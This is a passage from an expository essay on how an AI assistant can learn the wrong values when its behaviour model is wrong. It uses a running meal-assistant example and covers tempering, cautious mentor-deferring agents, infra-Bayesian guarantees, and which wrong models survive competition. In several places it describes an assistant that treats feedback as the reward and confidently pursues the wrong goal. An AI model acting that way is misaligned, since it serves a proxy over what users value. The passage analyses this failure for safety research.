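The new assistant therefore needs about 164 choices to reach expected odds of 100 to 1 under the snack default, or about 179 under the healthy one. The original assistant would need only ten if its simpler model were right. The new assistant learns more slowly because it attributes most of the user's behaviour to the default, which leaves less evidence about values. Even after 164 choices under the snack default, it still has about a 7% chance of favouring the wrong value.

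This repair also requires the designer to know how strong the effect is. If the assistant has to estimate it, the snack default alone is no longer enough to determine v. A rate of 30% could mean that the user values healthy meals and the default pulls them strongly towards snacks, or that they value snacks and slightly resist the default. Using both defaults shows which explanation is right if they pull equally hard in opposite directions. The assistant then estimates v at 0.27, which is too low but has the right sign. If one default may pull harder than the other, v is again undetermined, and the designer needs the kind of assumption required to learn biases from several contexts.

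### Slowing down the updates

A designer who doesn't know what is missing can make the learner trust its model less. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. In log-odds, the rule becomes

new log-odds = old log-odds + w × ln [ P(choice | v = +1) / P(choice | v = −1) ]

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews an argument for such changes that doesn't require a true hypothesis. An ordinary posterior is the distribution over hypotheses that best balances a small average log-likelihood loss on the data against a small KL divergence from the prior. Setting w below 1 gives the data less weight in this balance.

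With w = 0.4, the log-odds for the tempted user fall by an average of 0.08 per choice instead of 0.2. After 100 choices, the expected odds in favour of the false value are about 3,000 to 1, rather than about 500 million to 1. The tempered assistant reaches the same expected odds as the ordinary one after 250 choices instead of 100. It still converges to the best fit, because multiplying every log-likelihood by the same positive number cannot change which hypothesis has the highest average. Tempering also slows learning when the model is right, so reaching expected odds of 100 to 1 takes about 25 choices instead of ten.

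Tempering doesn't help the assistant choose defaults either. Starting from even odds, it still has a 16% chance of ending up certain of the wrong value, because w shrinks every step by the same factor and the default depends only on the sign of the log-odds. But tempering gives the prior more influence. With w = 0.5, an assistant that starts with log-odds of 3 in favour of the truth has a 0.004% chance of ending up wrong, down from 0.25% without tempering. If it starts equally confident in the false value, that chance rises from 93% to 99.5%.

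Tempering can correct overconfidence about a quantity that the learner estimates properly. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, a learner estimates an average and assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is 9. Setting w to 1/9 makes its intervals the right width. Jewson points out that a single w generally cannot correct the intervals for several parameters at once.

For the tempted user, the interval is in the wrong place. After 1,000 choices, an assistant that allows any v puts v between about −0.53 and −0.28. The designer would need a w of about 0.008 to widen the interval enough to reach the true value of +1, and 1,000 choices would then count as only eight. With more data, the interval would shrink and exclude +1 again.

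### When tempering does help

Berk's theorem describes learners that settle on the best fit, but under some wrong models the posterior doesn't settle on it. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated this with a simple curve-fitting problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise around 0. On tails, they put the point exactly at (0, 0).

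The learner considered polynomial curves up to degree 50 and assumed the noise was equally large everywhere. Its best-fit hypothesis was a flat line at 0, the true average of y at every x. The flat line had substantial prior probability, but after 100 data points the posterior strongly favoured complicated curves that predicted badly.

The points at (0, 0) caused the problem, although they lay exactly on the right line. They made the noise much smaller at 0 than elsewhere, which no single hypothesis could represent. An average over many complicated curves could imitate this, because the curves agreed near 0 and disagreed elsewhere. The average therefore had a better log-likelihood than the flat line, even though its estimate of the curve was worse. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the learner only on the noisy points, it did well.

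They repaired it with SafeBayes, a method that sets the power from the data. Here the power was about 0.4, and the learner's predictions became good again. Their evidence is experimental rather than a proof, and they say further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real data.

Their learner's best fit was the right answer, but the learner failed to reach it. Tempering can repair that kind of failure. It cannot repair the meal assistant's kind, because the meal assistant easily reaches its best fit and that fit is wrong.

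Even where tempering is appropriate, how to choose the power w in practice is an open question, according to Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*. They give conditions under which the tempered posterior mean is still consistent even if w depends arbitrarily on the data. Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to choosing w, because *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) shows that w makes no meaningful difference to predictions with moderate to large samples.

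Sometimes the opposite adjustment works better. Van der Vaart and colleagues found that their Q-learning agents performed better with a sharpened posterior, which understated the uncertainty. This wasn't exactly the reverse of tempering, because they sharpened the prior as well as the likelihood. They traced part of the problem to the prior, and performance improved when they used one that fit better.

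Another option is to replace the log-likelihood with a different measure of error. Jewson explains that this can change which parameter the learner converges to, while multiplying the same measure by a constant doesn't. Changing the measure helps most with rare events, because the log-likelihood sets no limit on the penalty for giving low probability to something that happens. Suppose an assistant thinks a user who values healthy meals would order a certain dish only once in a million meals, while a user who values snacks would always order it. One accidental tap on that dish then moves the log-odds by 13.8, which cancels the evidence from about 30 ordinary choices. A measure that penalises such errors less severely would reduce the effect of that tap.

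It would not help with the tempted user. If the assistant allows every v, v = −0.405 scores best on any measure that rewards accurate probabilities, because that value predicts the user's choices perfectly.

### Acting only when the plausible hypotheses agree

A learner can also keep its ordinary posterior and act more cautiously on it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that selects its world models in order of posterior probability, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst case among those models. A human mentor sometimes acts in its place, more often when the agent thinks the mentor might do much better.

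Suppose the meal assistant can either fill the kitchen with snacks or leave it alone. Filling it is worth +1 to a user who prefers snacks and −1 to one who doesn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The assistant fills the kitchen only after it has dropped v = +1 from the set. With a share of 95%, this happens when snacks lead healthy meals by three, and with a share of 99.9%, by seven.

| Share of the posterior covered | Chance of ever wrongly filling the kitchen if the behaviour model is right | Chance with the tempted user | Average wait with the tempted user |
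|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 100% | 15 choices |
| 99.9% | 0.09% | 100% | 35 choices |

When the behaviour model is right, extra caution makes the mistake about 50 times less likely. With the tempted user, it delays the same mistake by 20 choices. Caution over a set of hypotheses protects the user only if the set keeps a hypothesis under which the mistaken action is bad.

Joint realizability would keep it there, but possibly with a serious drawback. Suppose the designer adds the temptation hypothesis from earlier and gives it the same prior probability as the taste hypothesis. The user's choices on the spot don't change the odds between the two, so the cautious assistant never fills the kitchen with snacks. That is right for the tempted user, but a user who really prefers snacks never gets them.

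If the agent's models include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, it has the same guarantees as Mentee: it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety guarantee that, with high probability, a cautious enough agent will never be the first to cause any given event in a class the designer has allowed for.

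The designer doesn't have to know which events are dangerous. If nobody has ever served the user peanuts, a cautious enough assistant probably won't be the first to do so, even if nobody has mentioned an allergy. One of its models can match the true one perfectly until someone serves peanuts, and then predict a reward of 0 forever. Until then, no observation can lower that model's odds against the true one. Under a dogmatic prior, the same kind of model traps an agent in a bad policy, but here it prevents a dangerous experiment.

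The agent is an ideal rather than a practical design. Including every computable environment in the class makes the assumption about the environment easy to accept, but makes the posterior intractable. The agent may also be too cautious, since unprecedented events can be harmless.

Bengio and colleagues compare their cautious rule to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can overrule that member, but if the most worried member considers an action safe enough, the correct member does too. This argument fails if no member has the correct theory. Bengio and colleagues list partial theories as an open problem, since these might remove the need for a single theory that is correct about everything.

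They also show that limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. In their simulation of exploding slot machines, even a filter that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. A 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### Asking about what the evidence left out

Sometimes the learner's model contains the right feature, but the person's behaviour reveals little about it. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on avoiding a laptop and pay little attention to how close the cup gets to people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method for detecting poorly taught features and asking the person for new demonstrations of them.

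Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, avoid asking for another demonstration, because the person has already struggled to give a good one. Their robot shows two possible movements and asks which is better. It does this in three steps:

1. It sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant ones, with a language model's help on which are irrelevant.
2. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter.
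3. It picks the pair of movements whose answer should tell it most, and asks the person to focus on the poorly taught features.

In simulations with a robot arm, the second step improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the new starting beliefs and the explanations each helped significantly, and helped more together.

This method requires the relevant features to be on the robot's list already. If one is missing, choosing the most informative question can prevent its discovery. Suppose the meal assistant considers only how healthy food is, but the user also likes it hot. Hot soup and a cold salad are equally healthy, so every value of v predicts an even split between them. The assistant expects to learn nothing from this comparison and never offers it. If the designer included it anyway and the user chose soup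 nine times out of ten, the probability of nine or more soup choices under the assistant's model would be only 1.1%. Including a few questions that the learner expects to be uninformative can therefore help reveal a missing feature.

The method also adds assumptions. If the language model wrongly marks a feature as irrelevant, the robot starts out nearly certain that it doesn't matter. The robot also interprets each answer as if the person had considered only the features it mentioned, so it will misread answers from someone who also thinks about the laptop.

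### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

All these repairs rely on hypotheses that give a probability to everything the learner observes. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators developed, allows a hypothesis to leave some of these probabilities unspecified. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the learner judges an action by its worst expected result within the set.

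Suppose the user gives each day's food a thumbs up or down, and the assistant's reward is 1 for a thumbs up. One hypothesis might be that the healthy default earns a thumbs up on at least 60% of days and the snack default on at least 30%. This hypothesis doesn't specify what makes the rates vary above those floors. They may change with the weather, the user's mood or what the assistant did last week.

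Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the resulting game. An adversary picks a hypothesis from a known list. In each round, the learner acts, and the adversary then picks any distribution that the hypothesis allows for that action. The value of a hypothesis is the best average reward that the learner could secure against such an adversary if it knew the hypothesis. In the example, the value is 0.6, because the healthy default secures at least that much. Regret over T rounds is

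T × (value of the true hypothesis) − (expected total reward)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the assistant's average reward approaches at least 0.6, whatever determines the daily rates. The learner doesn't have to fully identify the true hypothesis, because it can ignore possibilities the adversary never uses.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove general bounds of this kind in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. The environment may change over time and react to the learner's past actions, as long as it always obeys at least one hypothesis on the list. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If the healthy default really earns a thumbs up on 90% of days, the hypothesis with a floor of 60% guarantees only 60%. Adding one with a floor of 85% would raise the guarantee to 85%.

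Appel and Kosoy's method isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with an efficient learner whose regret grows roughly like √T, which is close to the best possible rate. In this case, each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. An equation might fix how much the user eats in total but not how much of it is healthy meals and how much is snacks. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists for them.

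Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. When an observation rules out some futures, the agent keeps a record of what those futures would have been worth, so its later worst-case judgements stay consistent with its earlier plans. If every hypothesis contains just one distribution, its updates reduce to Bayes' rule. The agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners. However, it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes in which actions don't change the situation for later rounds.

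These guarantees replace realizability with a weaker assumption, that some partial hypothesis on the list is true. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the current general guarantees "pretty weak" but gives an example of the benefit. Suppose an adversary can make a turn bad for the learner, and does so on every turn whose number isn't divisible by a square greater than 1. No finite-state hypothesis describes this pattern exactly, so a learner with only such hypotheses may respond absurdly and still satisfy its guarantee. A partial hypothesis can specify that turns divisible by 4 or 9 are always good and leave the rest open. It allows up to 67% of turns to be bad, and the real pattern makes 61% bad. An adversary bound by this hypothesis would give up the other 6% if the pattern made the learner blunder on every turn, so a learner with low regret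 must be prepared for the pattern.

The guarantee is weak when an agent does better than its hypotheses require. In an example from the same assessment, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns but otherwise expects the worst. After some unexpected good luck, it is doing better than its benchmark, so the guarantee doesn't rule out touching the stove. Likewise, if the user gives the meal assistant a thumbs up on 90% of days and the benchmark from its best true hypothesis is 60%, the assistant could let approval fall to 60% and still have no regret. According to the assessment, a good guarantee probably still requires a very broad class of detailed hypotheses, and neither this theory nor the classical one has a good account of irreversible mistakes.

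A more basic limit for a value learner is that the framework assumes the reward is a known function of the learner's actions and observations. As with the regret bounds for assistance games, an assistant that treats feedback as the reward can have a strong guarantee and still pursue the wrong goal. Partial hypotheses can relax the assumptions about how the user behaves, but someone still has to specify how the evidence relates to values.

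### Which wrong models survive competition

Developers revise and replace models, and economists have asked which errors would survive this process. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) considers a population in which models that lead to better actions spread. A few agents switch to a broader model, fit it to the data everyone else has produced, and act on it. The old model persists if the new one doesn't lead to a better action.

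Suppose many meal assistants are in the snack equilibrium, each serving a user who values healthy meals. If a few of them also consider values near −1, such as −0.9, those assistants fit the data slightly better but still choose the snack default, so the equilibrium persists. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that every uniformly strict equilibrium resists such small changes.

A bigger change can succeed. Suppose a few assistants drop the assumption that defaults don't matter and adopt the enlarged model with the correct rates. They can learn that v = +1 from the existing data, because in the enlarged model that value predicts the observed 30% exactly. They then switch to the healthy default, and their users eat healthy meals on 80% of days instead of 30%. If the competition rewards what users really value, the new model spreads.

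If those assistants have to estimate the effect of defaults from data on the snack default alone, they may conclude that their users value snacks and slightly resist defaults. In that case, they keep the snack default and gain nothing. Fudenberg and Lanzani give other examples in which a better-fitting model leads to a worse action, because dropping one false assumption makes agents overcorrect. They also prove that every self-confirming equilibrium resists all changes of model, since no new model can explain the observed data better. Changing models would therefore not lead the assistant to offer the service it has never offered.

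Variety among agents makes errors easier to correct. When agents share a model but have different preferences, they take different actions, so their data cover more of the possible outcomes. An assistant that tries a new model may also do no better itself but still produce data that lead others to a better action. A developer could therefore learn more from assistants with different defaults than from uniform ones, as long as their users are similar enough to compare.

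Choosing between models by fit can be much slower. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies an agent that switches models when the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models gave the data, is high enough. In the snack equilibrium, the enlarged model gains only 0.0024 in log-likelihood per choice over the original two-value model. Reaching a Bayes factor of 100 would take about 1,900 choices, or more than five years at one choice a day. If the original model allowed any value of v, both models would fit perfectly, and the agent would have no lasting reason to switch.

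When agents interact, a wrong model can displace a correct one. He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, study agents who meet in pairs to play a game. They give conditions under which this can happen only if the wrong model leaves the agents something to infer from data. In one of their applications, a market with two companies, competition can favour a mistaken belief about how strongly demand responds to price.

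The result also depends on how developers measure success in the competition. If they count accepted meals, the tempted user's choices will favour assistants that recommend snacks.
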